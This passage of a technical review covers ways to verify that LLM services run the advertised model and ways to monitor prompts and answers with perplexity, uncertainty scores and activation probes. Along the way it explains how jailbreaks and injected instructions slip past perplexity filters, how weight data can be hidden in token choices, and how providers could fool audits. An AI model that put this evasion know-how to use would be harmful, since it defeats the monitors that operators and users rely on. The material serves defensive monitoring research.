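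The way the verifier combines scores also affects what it can detect. The researchers simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the logits and picked one of the two leading candidates at random. On the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, the plain average failed to detect this bug, but an average of only the rarest, largest mismatches detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

Hugging Face's software is a legitimate way to run Qwen3-30B-A3B, but when the researchers used it instead of vLLM, the misses were at least as large as those from cutting the cache to 8 bits. They left these runs out of the main baseline because including them would have hidden real degradation. That seems right for their purpose, but better statistics can't settle which implementations count as the advertised model, so somebody has to decide that before using the test to judge a provider.

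To run the check, the verifier needs the model's weights, so customers can use it only for open models, although a company with a closed model can use it on its own servers. The provider also has to accept a seed and reveal how its sampler uses the seed. The researchers didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. They propose a version of the check for this method that would require the server to record how it produced each token.

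At temperature zero the sampler always takes the top token, so the auditor and provider don't need to share a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this in November 2025 to audit five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score was close to that of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra turned out to be using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence and doesn't involve different weights. In principle, a provider could easily cheat this kind of audit by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

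### Comparing activations

When the provider and the verifier pick the same token, the verifier learns almost nothing about the computation behind it. Their activations still differ slightly, so the verifier learns much more if the provider sends some activations with the answer.

TOPLOC, published by Ong and colleagues in 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and packs them into a compact code. The verifier reruns the text and checks whether its own activations agree. In Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and verifier instead each multiply their full list of activations, at least 4,096 numbers in modern models, by the same random matrix, which reduces it to between one and 64 numbers. The verifier then measures the distance between the two short lists. This compression roughly preserves distances, so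 a large difference in the activations remains large in the short lists.

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUROC above 0.999 from two tokens, while the token-based check needed 300. It also needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Detecting an 8-bit cache on Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.999 required the provider to send about 0.31 bytes per token with Activation-DiFR and 0.63 with TOPLOC. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on an A100 and the verifier ran on an H200, Activation-DiFR required 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC required 32.

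Neither method checks the sampler. A provider could write any text it liked, run that text through the genuine model and send valid activations. At a 1% false alarm rate, Activation-DiFR was no better than guessing at detecting a wrong seed, while the token-based check detected one within 100 tokens. Checking activations is still useful against a provider who wants to save money, because producing valid activations requires running the expensive model. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both kinds of check when the stakes are high.

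Cryptographic proofs would give a stronger guarantee without the verifier having to rerun anything, but they are far too slow at present. One system cited in *DiFR* takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

### Data hidden in the choice of tokens

An intruder who controls a server could use its answers to smuggle out the model's weights. The choice between two equally plausible words can carry one bit, and a recipient who knows the code can collect those bits from ordinary-looking text. A filter for strange text may not catch this, because every word can be one the model might well have written.

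*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* uses the seeded check to close most of this channel. A gateway logs each prompt and answer with its seed, and a separate verification server recomputes a random sample of the answers. At each position, the server accepts any token that numerical noise could have produced in an honest run. An intruder who wants to stay undetected can therefore convey at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits at a position where the server would accept four tokens, and nothing where it would accept only one.

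In the paper's experiments, only about 2% of token positions left any choice, usually between two tokens. If the choice were always between two tokens, each token could carry about 0.02 bits on average, compared with 17 bits for a free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens.

In practice, about 0.1% of the tokens that Qwen3-30B-A3B sampled correctly got the most suspicious score possible. The scheme therefore also uses the token's rank among the raw logits. A low-scoring token counts as suspicious if it is among the model's top eight and dangerous if it is not. An intruder who hides data in suspicious tokens has at most eight options for each one, so each token conveys no more than 3 bits.

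With this addition, the paper's bound for Qwen3-30B-A3B is below 0.5% of the information an intruder could otherwise send. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The abstract puts the false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%), but the list of contributions gives it as 10⁻² per cent (0.01%). Because the scheme classifies individual tokens, a million honest tokens could produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. Anyone planning to staff a team to investigate the alarms should measure the rate on their own traffic.

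The bound covers any encoding the intruder might invent, so it is more convincing than a test against a few known hiding techniques. It assumes that the intruder can't alter the verification server or the logs, doesn't know which answers will be recomputed, and can send information out of the data centre only through the answers. The experiments used ordinary conversations, and the paper acknowledges that an intruder might find prompts that leave more positions open.

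### Tracking log probabilities over time

Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy to rerun. If the service returns log probabilities, they can at least compare them with those it returned earlier. Chauvin and colleagues do this by repeating their one-letter, one-token request at intervals.

Their test takes a set of requests from before a given moment and an equally large set from after it. For each token that appears in the results, it averages the log probability within each set. The score is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

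S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|,

where n is the number of tokens and āᵢ is the average for token i. Services return only the top few tokens, so a token may be missing from a response. The test then substitutes the lowest log probability in that response, since the missing value can't be higher.

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the test pools all the requests, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes S. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a score at least as large as the real one. Suppose one token's log probability was −0.50, −0.51 and −0.52 before, and −0.60, −0.61 and −0.62 after, so S is 0.10. There are 20 ways to split six values into two sets of three, and two of them give a difference that large, so the p-value is 0.1 and the evidence is weak. With ten values before and ten after, again with no overlap, the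 p-value would be about 1 in 92,000.

The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation because it averages out the usual fluctuation between requests. It also reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas a comparison of sampled text detected removal only when about half the weights were gone. The test was less sensitive to LoRA, a popular low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, because one LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

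At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, sending one such request every hour costs $0.14 a year. Hourly monitoring would cost $146 a year by comparing sampled text and $332 a year with the researchers' other baseline, a set of algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's results with the previous day's and flagged a change only when the score was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual score. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were on open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't answer and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

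The 37 are probably real shifts in the service, but nobody outside it knows what caused them. At least one looks trivial. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests an update to the software that converts numbers into text.

The method can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that shortens answers at busy times. A provider can also refuse requests for a single token. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, though OpenAI's own API still accepted one. The higher minimum makes monitoring more expensive.

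For open models, a customer can compare the service with the published weights. Miao and Fang (2025), in *User-side Model Consistency Monitoring for Open Source Large Language Models Inference Services*, compute measures from a local model's logits to tell whether a smaller or less precise version produced the provider's text. Unlike tracking changes over time, this can also expose a model that was wrong from the start. Miao and Fang ran their prototype on an RTX 3080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, by loading parts of the model into the card's memory only when needed.

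Any of these spot checks can miss a provider that changes the model or settings only some of the time. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which treats the model name in an API as a claim to test, distinguishes persistent deviations from intermittent ones and from routing that adapts to the request. If a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model at random, a customer who tests 20 requests has a 12% chance of never reaching the cheaper model. If the provider can recognise test prompts and route them to the claimed model, running more tests doesn't help, and the customer has to make the tests look like ordinary traffic.

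### When the API returns only text

Without log probabilities, the customer has to infer the model's probabilities from the tokens it produces. This is enough to detect large differences. LLMmap, a method described in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), uses the answers to eight prepared questions to distinguish 42 language model versions with over 95% accuracy. Its designers chose questions whose answers don't vary with small changes to a model, so it is unsuitable for detecting a quantised copy.

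Comparing many sampled answers with those of a trusted copy of the model is more sensitive. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this approach on 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models and found that 11 produced text statistically incompatible with the reference weights. The paper itself studies whether a cheaper signal, the distribution of one-token answers to trivial prompts, can identify the model behind an endpoint.

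Customers can't count on ordinary text to reveal quantisation, because results on detecting it conflict. Cai and colleagues found that classifiers couldn't tell quantised models from the originals by their text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier based on short runs of characters distinguished them almost perfectly for Llama 3 70B, with AUROCs of 1.00 for a 4-bit version and 0.99 for an 8-bit version. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the same classifier scored 0.53 and 0.45, about the same as guessing. The 70B result deserves some caution, because a control comparison between two nearly identical versions of that model gave 0.37 when it should have given about 0.5.

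Carefully chosen prompts can reveal a change in fewer requests. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. Suppose the tie is exact and a change to the model raises one of the two logits by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share of draws rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take an enormous number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the formula divides the gap by 0.001, and the share rises to 99.995%. If a prompt has one clear favourite, however, low temperature hides the change, because the service returns the same token every time before and after it.

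Their method, B3IT, finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. For most services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The customer then repeats these prompts from time to time. If a prompt used to split evenly between two tokens, the chance of getting the same token ten times in a row when nothing has changed is about 0.2%.

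In tests on altered open models, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that sees only text. The researchers also tested 131 live endpoints and easily found border inputs on most of them. At temperature zero, B3IT probably benefits from the numerical noise that interferes with other checks, since a server with perfectly repeatable arithmetic would break every tie the same way. But the output of such a sensitive prompt can also change because of a new graphics card or a software update, so a customer who gets an alarm should run a broader comparison before accusing the provider.

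### Harmful answers that match the reference

All these methods measure departure from a reference, whether malicious or accidental, so they cannot detect harmful behaviour that is part of the reference. If a user persuades the genuine model to give dangerous instructions, the verifier's copy gives the same instructions when run with the same prompt and seed, and the tokens match. A backdoor in the approved weights also passes the check. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* acknowledges this limit. Its scheme can catch a tampered server that leaks the weights, but not a model that reveals them as part of its intended behaviour.

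## Using perplexity and token confidence to flag bad inputs and wrong answers

A monitor has to judge the prompt or the answer itself to catch malicious prompts and mistakes by the genuine model. The probabilities that the model already computes are the evidence that requires the least extra computation. A low probability may indicate that a prompt is an attack or that an answer is wrong.

### The perplexity of a prompt

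A model can score a prompt just as the cross-entropy check scores an answer, by the probability it gives to each token. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ ln P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

where n is the number of tokens and P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5, as if the model had to choose among five equally likely tokens each time.

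Suppose a prompt has forty ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, followed by ten odd ones with a probability of 0.0005 each. The negative logarithms are 1.61 and 7.60, so the average is (40 × 1.61 + 10 × 7.60) / 50 = 2.81, and the perplexity is about 17. The ordinary tokens alone would have a perplexity of 5, but many harmless prompts also reach 17. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the same ten odd tokens would raise the perplexity only from 5 to 5.3.

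Filters therefore also score short stretches of the prompt, called windows. A ten-token window that covers exactly the odd tokens has a perplexity of 2,000. If the windows don't overlap, a boundary may split the odd tokens in half, and the two windows then score only 100 each. Overlapping windows avoid this with almost no extra computation, because the filter already has the token probabilities.

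### Gibberish and fluent attacks

Perplexity filters date from a time when the best-known automated attacks looked like gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested filters against harmful requests with an attached string of machine-optimised tokens that stopped many models from refusing. Across five models, at most 1% of these attacks got past a filter that scored the whole prompt, and none got past one that scored it in ten-token windows. Attacks tuned for low perplexity almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the tuning made them much weaker.

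The filters also flagged harmless, ordinary instructions. The whole-prompt filter flagged 6% of them on average and the windowed filter 9%, with the windowed filter's rate ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the scoring model. The researchers considered it untenable to reject about one in ten ordinary prompts. They suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks instead, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

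The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity found among plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed by design. The filter was meant to catch the gibberish, leaving the model to refuse the harmful requests.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested a perplexity detector on 100 fluent attack prompts that contained no gibberish. Running the prompts on six open models at five detector thresholds gave 3,000 records. The detector flagged none of them, although 346 were successful attacks. Because there were only 100 prompts, those successes include many repeats. About three quarters came from one model, IBM's Granite 4.1, which had complied with 56 of the 100 prompts when it had no filter.

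Perplexity measures how predictable each word is given the words before it, so a harmful request in fluent English can have low perplexity. Pratap and colleagues report that the attacks scored at or below the range of ordinary prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag most legitimate traffic. Alon and Kamfonas, who designed the filter, had already noted that it fails on prompts written by people.

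Google DeepMind found much the same with instructions planted in retrieved data. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), its researchers set a perplexity filter to flag 1% of harmless data, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They expected the filter to help only against the one attack they tested that produced random-looking tokens.

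Some text that looks like gibberish to a person can still pass a perplexity filter. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) applied five common encodings to about 20,000 English prompts and found that perplexity alone didn't clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals. Some encodings are probably too regular to have high perplexity, since the next token in a long string of ones and zeros, for example, is fairly easy to predict.

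Average characters per token was a simpler measure and worked much better. The tokenizer has long tokens for common words but has to build encoded text from short ones. In one example, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 when encoded, so the average fell from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. A threshold on this average classified more than 99% of the prompts correctly. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan needed an extra step to recognise them. A harmless encoded file would presumably trigger the check too.

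### Harmless text that scores high

Plenty of legitimate text is improbable. Jain and colleagues note that perplexity rises when text isn't fluent, contains grammar mistakes or doesn't follow from what came before. Typing errors, unusual names in code and languages that were rare in the scoring model's training data can also raise it. A filter with one threshold for everyone is therefore likely to flag some programmers, poor typists and speakers of less common languages more often than other people.

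People who filter training data have dealt with this for years by using separate thresholds. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes choosing one by hand for each collection of scanned documents. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text in Indian languages, used one per language. It started from the 80th percentile of clean text and raised the threshold where the filter was discarding good material. At the 80th percentile, a filter discards a fifth of the clean text. That loss is acceptable when building a training set, but a service using the same threshold on a million harmless prompts a day would get 200,000 false alarms.

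For live traffic, an operator can apply the same idea with a stricter target:

1. Sort the traffic into kinds that score differently, such as English prose, Hindi prose and code.
2. Collect harmless prompts of each kind and score them with the same model and window length as in service.
3. For each kind, set the threshold so that only the permitted share of these prompts exceeds it.
4. Measure the false-positive rate again on harmless prompts that played no part in setting the threshold.

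An operator who skips step 4 may get results that look better than they are. In a small test on source code, *SynthSentry* (2026), a detector of machine-written training data, flagged 7.8% of clean samples when its threshold was set on the same data used to fit the detector. With a separate calibration set, it flagged 6.7% in one setting and 1.1% in another.

Step 4 also has to cover each kind of traffic separately. *NormDetect* (2026), which detects machine-written web posts, warns that a threshold can meet its false-alarm target on all human text pooled together and still flag far more of the human text in one section of a site. It aims for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% overall and requires 95% confidence that the rate in each section is no higher than 1%. Even a section with no false alarms needs about 300 human-written samples to meet that requirement, and that many may be hard to find for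 a rare language.

Separate thresholds let some attacks through. If harmless code often contains windows with a perplexity of 2,500, the threshold for code has to be higher than that, and the monitor would miss the ten unusual tokens from the earlier example in any prompt classified as code.

### Uncertainty about words and about meaning

The same probabilities can help assess the model's answers. Researchers call a false or unsupported statement by a model a hallucination, and many detectors rely on the assumption that models hallucinate mostly when they are uncertain.

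Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If one token has all the probability, H is 0. If four tokens have 0.25 each, H is 1.39. The trouble is that a model can be uncertain about wording while being quite certain of the fact.

Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in *Nature* in 2024 with semantic entropy, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes as a measure of uncertainty about meaning. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) explains how to compute it. The monitor samples several answers to the same question at a high temperature, groups those that mean the same thing, and adds up the probabilities within each group. It then calculates entropy over the groups instead of the tokens. To group the answers, the paper uses a second model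 to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and puts answers with similar enough lists together.

Suppose someone asks three models for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. The table gives the entropy of the first token and the semantic entropy, assuming that each opening word is a single token.

| Possible answers and their probabilities | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
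|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "That's Canberra", "Australia's capital is Canberra" (0.2 each) | 1.61 | 0 |
| "Canberra" (0.4), "Sydney" (0.4), "Melbourne" (0.2) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| "Sydney" (0.95), "It's Sydney" (0.05) | 0.20 | 0 |

The model that always answers correctly has the highest token entropy of the three, so that measure makes it look the least reliable. Semantic entropy avoids this mistake and still flags the model that is guessing. Neither measure flags the model that always gives the wrong answer, Sydney, because its answers agree with one another and both entropies are therefore low.

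### How well these scores detect false answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters produced the answers, and GPT-4o-mini labeled them right or wrong. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models for three scores: the perplexity of the answer, semantic entropy from five sampled answers, and self-evaluation. In self-evaluation, the monitor asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability the model assigns to "False".

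| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.67–0.76 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.68–0.77 |
| Mathematics | 0.63–0.78 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.76–0.82 |
| Science problems | 0.51–0.65 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.54–0.64 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.59–0.64 |

These scores are modest, and some of the scores on summaries are close to guessing. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on question answering with all four models, despite its theoretical advantage and the extra answers it requires. Five samples may be too few to estimate it well, and many of the questions have short answers that leave little room for different wordings. Semantic entropy could still be useful for longer answers, but an operator should test it against perplexity before adopting it.

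Customers who see only text have weaker options. They can ask the model how confident it is, which gave AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.68 on question answering, or check whether other sampled answers contradict the first, which gave 0.63 to 0.74. Operators with access to activations can do better by training a classifier on them, which gave AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81 on the same questions.

### Confident mistakes

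Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples agree, even if the answer is wrong, as in the Sydney example. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers on which all the samples agreed were wrong.

A model can make confident mistakes even on questions it has learned to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly. They then put these questions in a slightly different setting, such as a request in the style of a child working on a school project, and collected the cases in which the model now got the answer wrong. For each measure of certainty, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the threshold, whether certainty was measured by token probability or semantic entropy.

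Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make it more confident in its wrong answers. About 20% of the wrong answers from the basic version of Mistral 7B had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-trained version had a probability of at least 0.9. Most services offer instruction-trained models, so an operator can't assume that a threshold from a basic model will work for them. Simhi and colleagues chose their settings to provoke mistakes, so their figures don't show how often confident errors occur in ordinary use.

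Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put each question to two open models in up to 30 wordings. They separated the errors that some change of wording or settings corrected from those that persisted through every change. On average, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the correctable ones.

The researchers then added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know". The model now gave that answer at least once for most of the questions it never got right, and confident persistent errors fell from 36% of all errors to 4%. On average, the detectors missed half of those that remained, though results differed widely between detectors. Allowing the model to say "I don't know" looks like an easy way to expose many of its errors, since a reader can see that answer without any detector.

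The detectors also gave their highest scores to answers in which the model expressed doubt. A test that counts such answers as hallucinations will make a detector look more useful than it is. Papers also differ in what they call a confabulation. Kim and colleagues use the word for a persistent error, whereas the 2024 work on semantic entropy used it for arbitrary wrong answers, which tend to vary from sample to sample.

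A low-confidence answer is worth sending to a person or checking against a document. High confidence shouldn't exempt an answer from its usual checks, because every score here comes from the same model that made any mistake in the answer.

### Perplexity drift across all traffic

An operator can also track the average score of all prompts from day to day. A lasting shift, called drift, shows that something about the traffic or the scoring has changed, possibly the users, their topics, or the model. In the following example, 90% of the tokens come from English prompts and 10% from Tamil prompts, until one of two changes occurs.

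| Situation | English perplexity | Tamil perplexity | Overall perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.4 | 20.1 | 8.2 |
| Tamil share rises to 30% | 7.4 | 20.1 | 10.0 |
| New model, same users | 9.0 | 24.5 | 10.0 |

The overall figure is the same in both cases, so the operator needs the figures for each language to tell whether the users or the model changed, and these are enough at least in this example. In practice, a new topic might raise the perplexity of both languages at once, which would look just like a new model. A new system prompt can also change the scores without any change in the users or the weights, because each token's probability depends on the text before it.

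To narrow down the cause, the operator can regularly score a fixed set of saved prompts, much as customers track log probabilities to detect a changed model. If those scores stay the same while the average for live traffic rises, the users or their topics have probably changed. The operator can also score all prompts with a separate model that never changes, so that an update to the main model can't affect the scores.

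Average perplexity is nearly useless for finding rare attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were gibberish with a perplexity of 2,000, the overall figure of 8.2 would rise by less than 0.01. Counting the prompts above the filter's threshold would reveal the change much sooner, but a surge of fluent attacks might not change either figure.

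## Building an activation probe and running it in production

A fluent attack can have the same perplexity as an ordinary prompt and still produce different activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that scores a model's activations for one property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. The model already computes these activations, so a probe adds very little computation.

Building a probe takes six steps.

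1. Define the property.
2. Collect examples with and without the property, and label them.
3. Run the examples through the model and record the activations of one or more layers.
4. Fit a classifier that turns the activations at each token into a score.
5. Choose a rule for combining the token scores into one score for the whole text.
6. Test the probe on traffic unlike the training examples.

### From labelled examples to a token score

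*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) describes probes for detecting conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. In the first attempts, a few words revealed the label, so a probe could have learned those words instead of the stakes. The researchers then asked GPT-4o for a range of situations, followed by messages about each one in four languages and several tones and lengths. They removed examples whose stakes GPT-4o rated as middling or uncertain, and examples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

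A developer can choose a layer by fitting a probe on each one and keeping the layer whose probe does best on held-out examples. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

s = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here h is the list of activations at one token (8,192 numbers in Llama 3.3 70B), w is an equally long list of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and adding b gives the raw score. With three activations, h = (1.5, 0.2, −0.4), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the raw score is 3 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.6, and σ turns it into 0.83. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5. Fitting adjusts w and b until examples with the property score close to 1 and the others close to 0. The language model's own weights don't change.

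### Combining the token scores

A document of 10,000 tokens might contain a harmful request of 20 tokens, each with a raw score of +4, while the other 9,980 tokens score −2. The mean is −1.99, which σ turns into 0.12, so a probe that averages over all tokens does not flag the document. The highest score and the average over a short window that covers only the request are both 4, which σ turns into 0.98.

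An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens should count most:

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ).

The list v scores each token, and the list q determines that token's share of the total weight. A softmax probe is simpler because it sets the weight from the token's score. The table compares the rules on three texts. The twenty harmful tokens are next to one another, and the softmax probe weights each token by exp(score).

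| Rule | 20 harmful tokens in 10,000 | 20 harmful tokens in 900,000 | One stray +4 in 10,000 harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.99 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Softmax-weighted average | 0.68 | −1.95 | −1.77 |
| Highest average of 10 neighbouring tokens | 4 | 4 | −1.4 |
| Highest single token | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Softmax weighting works at 10,000 tokens but fails at 900,000, where the many tokens with tiny weights together outweigh the twenty with large ones. Taking the maximum finds the request at any length but also flags the harmless text because of one stray token.

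The maximum therefore causes more false alarms in long texts, which are more likely to contain a stray high score. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold, independently of its neighbours, the maximum would flag 1% of texts with 1,000 tokens, about 10% with 10,000 and practically all with 900,000. A short window is a reasonable compromise, but a 200-token window around the same twenty tokens would average −1.4 and miss them.

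### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues found that mean, softmax and attention pooling did best on their task, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. They tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, five of natural text and one synthetic, which included medical notes, mental-health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The average AUROC was above 0.91, although the probes were trained only on examples generated by GPT-4o.

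That was about as good as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned to do the same job. An attention probe performs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of the 16 billion that a model with 8 billion parameters performs. This comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, which is fair when the operator is already running the large model to answer the user.

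At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a probe this weak shouldn't block users by itself, but could select conversations for a closer look. Live traffic would probably be harder to classify, because the researchers left ambiguous conversations out of the test sets. GPT-4o labelled the training and test data, so the probes may have learned its criteria for high stakes, although people who checked the labels mostly agreed with them.

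A probe can improve quickly when trained on examples from the setting where it will run. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the test sources to the synthetic data raised the AUROC significantly, and with more, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. An operator with even a few dozen labelled cases from real traffic should train on them.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Dilution is a serious problem for probes on Google's Gemini models, which accept prompts of about a million tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms are hard to avoid because network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

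The researchers trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, using activations from a layer halfway through the model. The tests included harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and similar prompts with a harmful request inserted. They also included conversations that became malicious over several turns, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The table compares some of the probe designs with a prompted language model, which is in the last row.

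| Design | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 0.5% | 99% | 63% | 48% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 14% | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| Attention | 0% | 88% | 36% | 43% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29% | 36% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then the maximum | 1.2% | 3% | 26% | 42% |
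| Design found by automated search | 1.7% | 5% | 32% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 6% | 14% | 21% |

The first three rows match the arithmetic of pooling. Averaging over the whole input missed nearly all the long attacks. The moving average found them but also flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their results the attention probe raised none there and missed 88% of the attacks, which dilution explains better.

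They also tried MultiMax designs, which score each token in several learned ways, take the highest score from each, and add them up. Two versions missed no long attacks but flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose the windowed design for their further experiments. It was trained only on short prompts, yet it did about as well on long ones as the attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

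The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps those that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and found maximum-based pooling by itself. The resulting probe was statistically indistinguishable from the best hand-made ones.

The windowed probe's overall test error was 2.6%. This is a weighted average in which the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the miss rate, because the researchers wanted to leave ordinary users alone. The probe's error was much higher on some kinds of input. It flagged 7% of short, harmless security questions, and it missed 9% of short, plainly worded attacks and 42% of rewritten attacks.

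Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't describe the deployed design or give its error rates on live traffic, so outsiders can't tell how closely the deployed probes match these results.

### Anthropic's probes for Claude

Anthropic published figures from live traffic in the same month. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike Google's probe, which reads only the prompt, this one keeps scoring while Claude writes its answer, so the service can stop the answer partway. It joins the activations from every layer into one list. In Anthropic's tests, probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try an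 all-layer design.

Scoring a text as it grows complicates the training, because each label describes a complete exchange. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless words, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary fitting would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the raw scores over 16 tokens and weighting the training error at each position by

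exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at position t. A position that scores −4 gets about a three-thousandth of the weight of one that scores +4. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal. In service a running average replaces the 16-token window, since it needs only one stored number.

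The researchers replayed about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to get around Claude's safety rules. With the probe set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers cut off the conversations at 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about dilution in prompts of a million tokens.

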